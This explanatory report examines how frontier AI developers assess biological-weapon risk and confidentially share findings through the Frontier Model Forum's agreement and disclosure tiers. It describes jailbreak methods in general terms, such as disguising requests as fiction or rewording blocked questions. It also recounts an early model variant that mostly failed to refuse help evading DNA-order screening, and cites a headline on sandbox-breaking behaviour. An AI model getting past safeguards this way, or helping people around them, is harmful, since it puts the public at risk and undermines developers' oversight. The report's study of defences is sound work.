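# Confidential sharing of biological threat information among frontier AI developers

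## Why AI companies hold back findings about biological misuse

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Before such a company releases a model, it tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and after the release it watches for people who try. The company learns which laboratory problems its models can solve, how its protections fail and what suspicious users ask for. It publishes some of this information in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and keeps the rest internal or shares it in confidence. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry-funded non-profit, have had a signed agreement to share some of the rest with one another, but not with the public or, by default, with governments.

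### Where the knowledge comes from

The simplest source of these findings is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Publishing such scores carries little risk, but the text of a model's correct answers would be more useful to someone intending harm.

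In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand, much as an adversary would. SecureBio's virologists tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra with high-risk questions to see how much the model knew and whether it would answer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. About half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

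Developers begin monitoring for misuse once customers have the model. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Monitoring is harder with AI agents, which use outside tools to carry out long tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that signs of misuse may be scattered across tool calls, code and data access rather than in a single exchange, as with a chatbot. A developer that watches for such patterns ends up with detailed records of how people attempt misuse.

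Testers also examine safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse, screen for dangerous content with separate programs called classifiers, and ban accounts. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that Anthropic serves an answer from another model, Opus 5, instead. Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give the help its safeguards should block, and for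 any other gaps. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers on and off to learn whether the model would refuse by itself.

### Capability thresholds, and where the leading models stand

Developers use this evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or run further tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of six member companies and finds slight variations on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what other resources already allow.

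The Forum acknowledged that developers must judge for themselves how much help counts as "significant", which makes companies hard to compare. Companies also use different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, so the same model could in principle cross one company's threshold but not the other's. The Forum also advised against relying on any single test, and acknowledged that it was still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

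OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 illustrates how a score turns into a rating. OpenAI released this biology model on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only. It has the same weights (the numbers that define how a model works) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. This adjusted score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of its High threshold. After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High.

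Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The models' risk ratings have risen little since then, but the developers have become less sure of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections for the tests behind a High rating and those behind the next level, Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Under the definitions OpenAI used in May 2025, a High model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. A Critical model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete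 the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. thezvi doubted that the models deserve a Critical rating but was not confident about it.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that can substitute for the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

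Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2. According to the system card passages quoted there, expert teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

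### How uncertain the measured risk is

These ratings rest mostly on computer-based tests of what models can do. The Active Site study is the largest test so far of how much models help people in a laboratory, and its results are a reason for caution in treating a rating as a measure of danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial in which 153 participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI models. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had the models. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

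Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect, so the result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, they estimated a chance of about 36% of detecting a doubling of the odds. In cell culture the AI group did better, 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of conventional significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a credible interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI help lowered success, to 2.62.

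The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a later review of participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that this matters. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did the review for SecureBio and the think-tank RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the cloning task, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments before doing any bench work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 ended up using a wrong combination in the lab. Four more used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on step, and 12 of them (41%) did. So bad advice from the models probably held people back, along with poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several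 of those mistakes, so a repeat with current models could well find more uplift, though how much more is a guess.

Active Site published its trial results only after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had weighed the ethical risks of publication and given permission. The Forum, which helped fund the trial, had one representative on the board.

### Three reasons for not publishing

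A board like that worries about an information hazard, the risk that true information, once spread, helps someone cause harm. A working jailbreak is the clearest example. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity draws harmful actors to an idea they would otherwise have missed. News that models have become good at a particular laboratory step gives a hostile reader a place to start, even though it contains no instructions.

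Trade secrets are another reason to hold back findings. A detailed account of a failed safeguard can reveal how a developer builds its classifiers, what its unreleased models can do, or how it tests them. Some of these secrets belong to people outside the company. One OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, according to the system card text quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

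The third reason is legal and reputational exposure. A written record that a company knew about a gap in its safeguards could help a plaintiff or a regulator, and news of the gap brings bad press. Anthropic's announcement about the scientists it blocked can serve as evidence that monitoring works, but it is also an admission that people had been using Claude for the conduct that led to the blocks.

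Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding findings to protect the public or to protect itself. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency", but a redaction looks the same to readers whichever motive is behind it.

### Who should hear about a finding

The motives do lead to different choices, though, as one of SecureBio's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra shows. A SecureBio benchmark tests whether an AI agent will help evade the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. With their classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The model went on sale on 17 November, and SecureBio published an account of the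 episode on 2 December. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked anyway. The low refusal rate still mattered because a jailbreak can get past classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

Suppose it is 31 October and someone at OpenAI has to decide who else should know about the flaw. If the only worry is the information hazard, the public should wait, since the news would tell an attacker which model to try and which layer of protection to target. Other developers should hear at once, because their next models could have the same weakness. If the worry is trade secrecy, Google and Anthropic are the last companies that should learn how an unreleased OpenAI model behaves, but telling a government office with a duty of confidentiality would be tolerable. Fear of lawsuits and headlines is a reason to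 tell nobody, least of all a regulator. By December the repair had removed most of the hazard, but a fixed flaw can still embarrass OpenAI and interest its rivals.

A developer with a sensitive finding can therefore publish it, tell a government, tell other developers, or keep it to itself. The Forum sorts biology test results into three tiers along similar lines. Telling other developers is the odd choice, because they are both the people best able to use a warning and the sender's competitors.

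Whether confidential sharing deserves trust depends on what the companies share, what legal protection they have, and who can check the information. A company might share only a warning that a gap exists, or the exact prompt that exploits it. Rivals who exchange information can run into antitrust law, and a confidential memo can surface in court. Checking is difficult even when a developer publishes its verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* was an outside review based only on public evidence, which it notes depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from a May 2026 system card. Outsiders with access to the model could rerun an automated test but could hardly repeat an exercise that needs teams of experts and graders, and a confidential message between two companies gives them nothing to rerun.

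## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum manages the agreement that its six members signed in March 2025. Almost everything outsiders know about the agreement comes from the Forum, which those six companies fund and control.

### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 to identify good safety practices, support research and set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others with a stake. The Forum announced Chris Meserole as its executive director that October, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to its *Publications* page.

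The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* of December 2025 lists three criteria for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and intend to contribute. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify with a model that trails the leaders by most of a year.

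The members fund the Forum through fees and control it through its board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows $2.0 million in membership dues and $1.03 million in spending. About a fifth of the spending, $202,278, went on legal fees. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, according to the annual report. Each voting member appoints one director. In December 2025 the board had one director from each of the six companies, most of whom worked in policy. For example, OpenAI's director was its head of national security policy, and Anthropic's was its head of global affairs.

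On the same tax return, the Forum reported that independent accountants had not audited its accounts and that it had no written policies on whistleblowers or on keeping documents. That is unremarkable for an organisation that hired its first employee below the director in March 2024, and the Forum may well have adopted such policies since. But by then it was already working on an agreement about handling confidential information.

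### From briefings to a signed agreement

The Forum started with information that its members were publishing anyway. It arranged briefings on the lessons of Anthropic's publications about several jailbreaks and of OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe people caught misusing its models. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum also helped to notify researchers who did the same work at other firms. A company gives up little by telling its rivals about something it is willing to publish, so these notifications tested whether the firms knew whom to contact more than whether they trusted each other. They established, say, who at Google should hear from Anthropic's jailbreak researchers.

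Companies needed more reassurance before they would share information they did not intend to publish. Over about a year, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could tell one another and to put legal protections in place, including measures to comply with antitrust law. On 28 March 2025, it announced that every member had signed the agreement.

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), written for a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on 4 June, describes the agreement as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all the Forum's members are party. The word "side" suggests that it is separate from the ordinary terms of membership. The Forum has not said publicly whether signatories ever have to report anything, so a company might be able to sign and read what the others send without sending anything itself.

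### What the agreement covers

Information shared under the agreement must fit one of three categories. The agreement is meant for risks distinctive to frontier AI, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

The first category is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, which the Forum defines as those that may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of a frontier model. Its examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and other ways to bypass safeguards. A prompt that gets a pathogen question past a biology classifier would clearly qualify. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks, so a company can apparently send the working prompt as well as a description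 of it.

The second is threats, defined as "threats directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". The examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors (the routes an attacker takes) and cyber-threat indicators (traces such as an internet address an attacker has used before). A group that tries to steal a model's weights fits this definition well.

The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of frontier AI that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are abilities related to developing CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy (a model's capacity to act without human direction). For example, a developer could report that its new model suddenly solved virology problems its predecessor could not.

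One finding can belong to two categories. When SecureBio discovered that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help evade the software that screens DNA orders, it had found both a dangerous capability and a gap in the model's refusal training. OpenAI could have described the episode to other members as either. The choice would have mattered because members can use a capability report to decide what to test for, and a vulnerability report to look for possible flaws in their own models.

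### What recipients may do with the information

The agreement also limits how a company can use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published on 12 May, lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that detect threats, and build up intelligence such as profiles of threat actors |
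| Safe development of models | Guide safety-specific development, for instance by generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
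| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Shape internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

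If Anthropic sent Google a set of prompts that defeat a biology classifier, Google could run them against its Gemini models, generate variations to train its own classifier, add them to its standard tests and search for similar attempts by its own customers. It could not use them in a sales pitch to persuade a pharmaceutical company that Gemini is safer than Claude. Sharing the prompts is therefore less risky for Anthropic than it would be without conditions.

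The limits protect some secrets better than others. Plans for a new product fall outside all nine permitted uses. But knowledge of how to build a good safeguard is also commercially valuable, and the list allows a rival to copy it. For example, a detailed account of a failure in Claude Fable's biology safeguards, and of the repair, would help a competitor sell a similar product. A limit on use is also hard to enforce when people can remember the information. A Google engineer who learns through the Forum that an unreleased OpenAI model can design a difficult experiment can follow the rules and still know this the next time her colleagues discuss their own release.

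Membership protects secrets more simply, by limiting how many companies receive them. Only six do, and each has satisfied the others that it takes safety seriously. Each also has secrets that the other five could expose in return, which gives it a reason to protect theirs even without goodwill. A member that leaked or exploited a warning would probably stop receiving warnings if the others found out.

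The Forum made a related case for the narrow scope in its May brief, arguing that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It added that focusing on a few well-defined risks lets it bring together the teams that build the defences so they can exchange what they need. A broad mandate can overwhelm people with reports that lack context, and a warning can still miss whoever needs it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. The agreement seems to deal best with the fear of competitive disadvantage. Keeping governments out of the channel by default reduces the fear of penalties. Legal liability is harder to address because an agreement among companies cannot by itself stop a court from ordering one of them to hand over its messages.

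### A banned user moves to another company

A simple case shows how much depends on the agreement's wording. Suppose Company A and Company B are both members of the Forum. Company A finds that a customer has spent weeks asking how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and bans the account. The next day the same person opens an account with Company B. This situation seems to fit the Forum's stated purpose for voluntary sharing, since its May brief recommends voluntary channels for early warnings and near misses that fall short of what a law might require a company to report.

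Company A knows who the user is, what they asked, how they tried to get around the safeguards, and how much information they got from the model. Company B would like to know this too.

The vulnerabilities category covers the method the person used to get around the safeguards. If the person disguised the questions as research for a novel and the model answered, Company A can describe the trick to Company B, which can check whether it works on its own model and fix the flaw if it does. But Company B still does not know that this customer is looking for other ways around the safeguards. If the person asked openly and the model refused every time, the safeguards worked and Company A has no flaw to report.

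The capabilities category covers the model's output. Company A can warn that its model gave competent advice on a particular step, and Company B can then test its own model on the same step. Again, the warning is about a model and includes nothing about the customer.

The remaining category, threats, is the only one in which the Forum mentions people, and there is a reasonable argument that it covers banned users. The Forum's examples include "potential threat actors", and the permitted uses include profiling threat actors and detecting potential misuse. Those uses would make little sense if members never told one another about people who misuse a model. Someone who uses a jailbreak is also manipulating the model in the ordinary sense of the word.

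But the definition is about threats to models, not threats to other people like the one in this example. A customer who pays for an account and asks a model plain questions has not gained unauthorised access to anything, and asking a question is hardly manipulation. The list of permitted uses doesn't settle the matter, since it governs what a recipient may do with information that another company was entitled to send. So the agreement probably covers information about a person who tricks the model into helping with a pathogen, but may not cover information about one who asks for help directly.

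In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model, in violation of the competitor's terms of service. Meserole told Congress that this is a serious security threat because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Someone who opens thousands of accounts to copy a model fits the definition of a threat much more clearly than someone who opens one account to make a weapon. The full text of the agreement may address this, but the Forum's summaries do not. A cautious lawyer at Company A who had only the summaries would hesitate to send a name.

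Privacy law gives companies another reason to hesitate to share information about their users. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for passing a customer's personal data to another company. Preventing serious harm might qualify, but the company would have to weigh that interest against the customer's rights and share only what was necessary. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of communication services may reveal of their customers' messages. It lets them disclose messages to a government agency in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but has no equivalent exception for disclosure to a competitor. How far the act applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled. None of the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mentions user data.

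Company A could instead send a hash of the person's email address, a scrambled code that Company B could compare with the codes for its own customers' addresses. The code would probably still count as personal data in Europe, because its purpose would be to let Company B recognise a customer. Or Company A could leave out identity and describe a pattern, such as the order of the questions and the cover story that went with them, and Company B could search its own records for something similar. Patterns are the safest thing to send, and the agreement's emphasis on detection and monitoring suggests that members do send them. However, the banned user can change a pattern much more easily than a name.

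Warning other members about a banned user helps only if that person goes to one of them. xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not members. The person could also download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no company could ban them. Requiring members to have a record of safety work keeps the channel trustworthy, but the developers with the weakest protections, where a banned user has most reason to go, may then be the last to hear a warning.

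### What the Forum says the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents: the announcement of March 2025, the update of February 2026 and the brief of May 2026.

In the February update, the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, mentioning security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and "enhanced safety protocols". It said this had supported the companies' efforts to make their models and systems safer. By May, it was making the stronger claim that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name an improvement in either document, so it is unclear whether anything changed between February and May or the Forum just described the same results more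 boldly.

The safety protocols mentioned do not obviously belong in any of the three categories, because they are defensive measures. They may have accompanied reports of the flaws they address. Or members may read the categories broadly, in which case Company A might find it easier to warn Company B than the definitions suggest.

The most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a good purpose or a bad one. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask how to grow a virus more efficiently. According to the February update, the Forum used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for evaluating them. Companies have good reason to share information on this problem, because people with bad intentions can turn to a company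 that answers more freely than the rest, while a company that answers less freely loses scientists as customers, a risk Anthropic already runs with Fable. These resources are the only ones the Forum attributes to the agreement that explicitly concern biology. The jailbreak repositories may well include biological examples, but the Forum hasn't said so.

In February the Forum hoped to say more about the dual-use resources later in the year. As of September 2026, its list of publications included a July brief on testing models in several languages for CBRN and cyber risks and the July brief on AI agents and biological tools, but no title on the list mentioned dual-use prompts. The Forum may have shared the material privately. It has said it wants to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and test questions about pathogens are an obvious candidate.

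These claims come from an organisation whose board consists of the companies it is describing, but they are plausible. A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak once it has fixed the flaw, and every member gains if nobody's model becomes the easy one to exploit. An account of a single case would be much better evidence, such as a statement by Microsoft that it had repaired a particular weakness because Meta had warned it, but the Forum has not published one. It has also not said how many reports members have sent, how many concerned biology, whether all six companies contribute or how long a warning takes to arrive. In his written testimony to Congress in June, Meserole gave no figures either and referred legislators to the February update for details of the channel.

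### Can outsiders judge an agreement they cannot read?

The Frontier Model Forum has not published the text of its information-sharing agreement, and its summaries mention neither penalties nor audits. Outsiders therefore can't confirm what the agreement requires of companies, who checks that they comply, or what happens if they don't. The existence of a signed agreement doesn't show that the Forum can discipline its members, since an industry body set up for publicity could have one too.

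The Forum's structure makes enforcement a more pressing question. If OpenAI used one of Anthropic's warnings to gain a commercial advantage, Anthropic would struggle to notice, because the misuse would take place inside OpenAI. If Anthropic did notice, it could complain to the Forum, but OpenAI has a seat on the Forum's board. Anthropic might be able to sue for breach of contract, depending on the agreement's text, which only the signatories and their lawyers have seen. In practice, the main sanction is probably that the other companies would stop sharing, which would punish the offender but also end the exchange.

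The Forum has not answered this criticism directly, but its case for trust and narrow scope serves as a reply. It argues that companies volunteer information only if they feel safe, and that they would soon stop using a channel that exposed them to regulators, rivals or plaintiffs. This is a convincing reason to keep the messages themselves confidential. Publishing them would spread the jailbreaks and embarrass the companies that had been honest, which would discourage companies from sharing more.

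The case for hiding the rules is weaker. The Forum has already published the categories and the permitted uses, apparently without deterring anyone, and a clause on penalties seems no more sensitive than those. There might be a reason to withhold the parts that describe security procedures, but that would justify redacting only a few passages.

Statistics are a harder case. With only six members, a report that one company had disclosed one biological flaw in March might be enough for a journalist to identify the company and the model. Published counts could also tempt members to send trivial reports to raise the total, and Meserole urged Congress to prefer signal to volume. Annual totals for each category would make identification much less likely, but members could still be tempted to inflate them. An outside auditor with a duty of confidentiality could avoid both problems by reading a sample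 of the messages and reporting only whether members follow the rules and act on the warnings. The Forum has not said whether it has considered such an audit.

The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the channel exists and that members use it. It is unknown how much the channel has reduced the risk of biological misuse, and the Forum's statements give little indication of how many reports members have exchanged.

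### Plans to widen the circle

The Forum's founders asked for a mechanism that would connect companies with governments and other groups, but so far it connects only the Forum's members with one another. The Forum describes this as a first step. In February 2026 it said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to set up more secure channels with governments and others as needed, and to make its practices compatible with any incident-reporting systems that emerge. In May it repeated that it was working to include other developers and exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners".

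Each expansion weakens one of the features that the Forum credits for the channel's success. With more companies, a warning about a banned user would reach more of the places where that user might turn up, but each secret would also have more recipients, some of which might not meet the Forum's standard for a record of safety work. The Forum has not said whether outside companies in the pilot would sign the same agreement, receive everything that members receive, or have to contribute to take part. A sensible compromise would be to give outsiders the jailbreaks, which they need to protect their own models, and keep reports on the abilities of unreleased models among the members. The three categories of information would make this division fairly easy.

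Sharing information with governments poses a different problem, because they can penalise the companies that confide in them and may have to release documents to the public. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. He also advised legislators to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He counted the Forum's own agreement among the existing channels, along with the arrangements many developers have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. This advice is sensible because trust takes time to build. But Meserole heads one of these channels and could be expected to favour them, and a channel that outsiders cannot inspect is hard to compare with a new one.

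By December 2026, the Forum did not appear to have announced any results from the pilot or published anything further about the agreement. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relayed a report that the two companies, both Forum members, were still negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, without keeping the data they collected. Under the Forum's agreement, OpenAI learns about a weakness in Claude if Anthropic finds it and chooses to disclose it. The reported deal would let OpenAI look for the weakness itself. However, it covers only models already on sale, so it would not have helped anyone find the refusal problem in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

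Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cited people familiar with the matter. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body was modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. All three companies already belong to the Forum, which can document good practice but has no published power to enforce it.

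## The Forum's three disclosure tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises testers on how much to reveal about a model's biological abilities. The short brief, published on 18 March, ten days before the Forum announced the agreement, covers benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies. Tier 1 information can go to the public, Tier 2 information to trusted networks, and Tier 3 information only to people who need it to deal with the danger. The advice is not binding but, unlike the agreement, it is public.

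### What belongs in each tier

The Forum describes the tiers as precautionary. Testers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. A tester who is unsure about a detail should hold it back, even if it is probably harmless. The Forum recognises that withholding details makes it harder for other researchers to repeat a study, compare methods and judge whether to trust the result.

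The table lists all eighteen kinds of information. An asterisk means that the right tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Information | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | State it clearly |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field and, in general terms, the sub-field, such as virology |
| 1 | High-level methods | Name the type of test and its general content; for a benchmark, print one example question without hazardous details |
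| 1 | Methods of public benchmarks | Report in full |
| 1 | Participant profile | Describe participants' training in biology and experience with the model |
| 1 | Models tested* | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| 1 | Task examples* | Publish harmless examples and present them as low-risk |
| 1 | Analysis methodology* | Explain the calculations in enough detail for critics to assess them |
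| 1 | Key high-level findings* | Give the models' accuracy, human performance and the general level of risk |
| 1 | Results of public benchmarks | Report in full |
| 1 | Study limitations | Admit weaknesses such as low statistical power or bias |
| 2 | Fully specified threat models* | Share only with trusted contacts |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Share the detailed design, including sensitive or proprietary material |
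| 2 | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | Share what the results imply about real harm |
| 2 | Model enhancements* | Share how testers improved the model's performance |
| 3 | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Tell only those who need the information to make decisions |
| 3 | Training data | Keep private the data that made a model better at a biology benchmark |
| 3 | Private datasets | Give them only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them |

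Eight items have an asterisk, and footnotes add exceptions for two more, letting testers keep the sub-field private or describe the participants only in general terms, depending on the results. That leaves five items that a tester could promise to publish whatever the study found: the research question, the type of test, public benchmark methods, public benchmark results, and the study's limitations.

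A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. A developer can safely tell the public that it worries about novices making a known virus. A fully specified threat model might also name the virus, the skills the attacker would need and the steps at which an AI model would help most. That is close to an attack plan, so the Forum reserves it for Tier 2 and advises testers to keep the gravest threats mostly private even there.

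### Who counts as a trusted network

The Forum gives five examples of Tier 2 recipients: relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators, which pass information between organisations. It sets no criteria for admission and does not say who decides whether a researcher is trusted, whether recipients must sign anything or whether they may pass the information on, so in practice the tester decides. AI developers need not belong to the Forum to qualify, so a trusted network could include xAI, which is not part of the agreement.

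The Forum recommends sharing Tier 3 information only with people "for whom the information is decision relevant", such as the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the evaluator or national security bodies. The engineer who has to fix the classifier needs the full details of a working jailbreak, but a university virologist may have no reason to see them, even as a trusted contact. Similarly, a government agency might learn the details of a threat model as a trusted contact, but learn the jailbreak only if it had a decision to make about it.

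### One study with two possible results

A hypothetical uplift study shows how much depends on the results. A developer recruits 100 biology students who have never worked with viruses and asks each to work out why an attempt to grow a harmless virus failed. Half can use the developer's new model, and the others have only the internet. Virologists mark the answers without knowing who had the model. In the internet group, 10 of the 50 students find the fault.

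Suppose that 11 of the 50 students with the model find it too. The developer can then publish everything in Tier 1, including the model's name, an example task, both success rates and the limitations. The detailed design would stay in Tier 2, because the Forum recommends sharing the in-depth methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them private. An outside statistician could still work out from the two success rates that the study is too small to exclude an improvement of about 18 percentage points, which would nearly double the students' success rate. If the developer had claimed that its model gives novices no help, the statistician could point out that the evidence does not support the claim.

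Now suppose that 35 of the 50 students with the model find the fault, several of them by rewording questions that the safeguards had blocked. The model has probably crossed a capability threshold. The Forum says researchers may then keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. The example task moves to Tier 2 or Tier 3 if it contains anything hazardous. The published analysis leaves out details that would reveal which dangerous abilities the model has. The rewording trick belongs in Tier 3, and while it still works, the developer should not name the affected model or publish the findings that point to the trick. Trusted contacts may learn that a model has a weakness, but not which model or how to exploit it.

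The public might then read only that a controlled trial with biology students had led a developer to rate one of its models as high-risk. The public would therefore learn least about the results that gave it most reason to ask questions, and nobody outside could check whether the rating was right or whether the developer had done enough about it.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because the rewording trick could help an attacker directly, and so could a realistic task that exposes what the model does well. But nobody could learn how to do anything from the number "35 of 50". Its only danger is that it attracts attention, which a high-risk rating does anyway. The precautionary rule would still let a cautious developer withhold the number, since it would be hard to be highly confident that nobody would take an interest in it.

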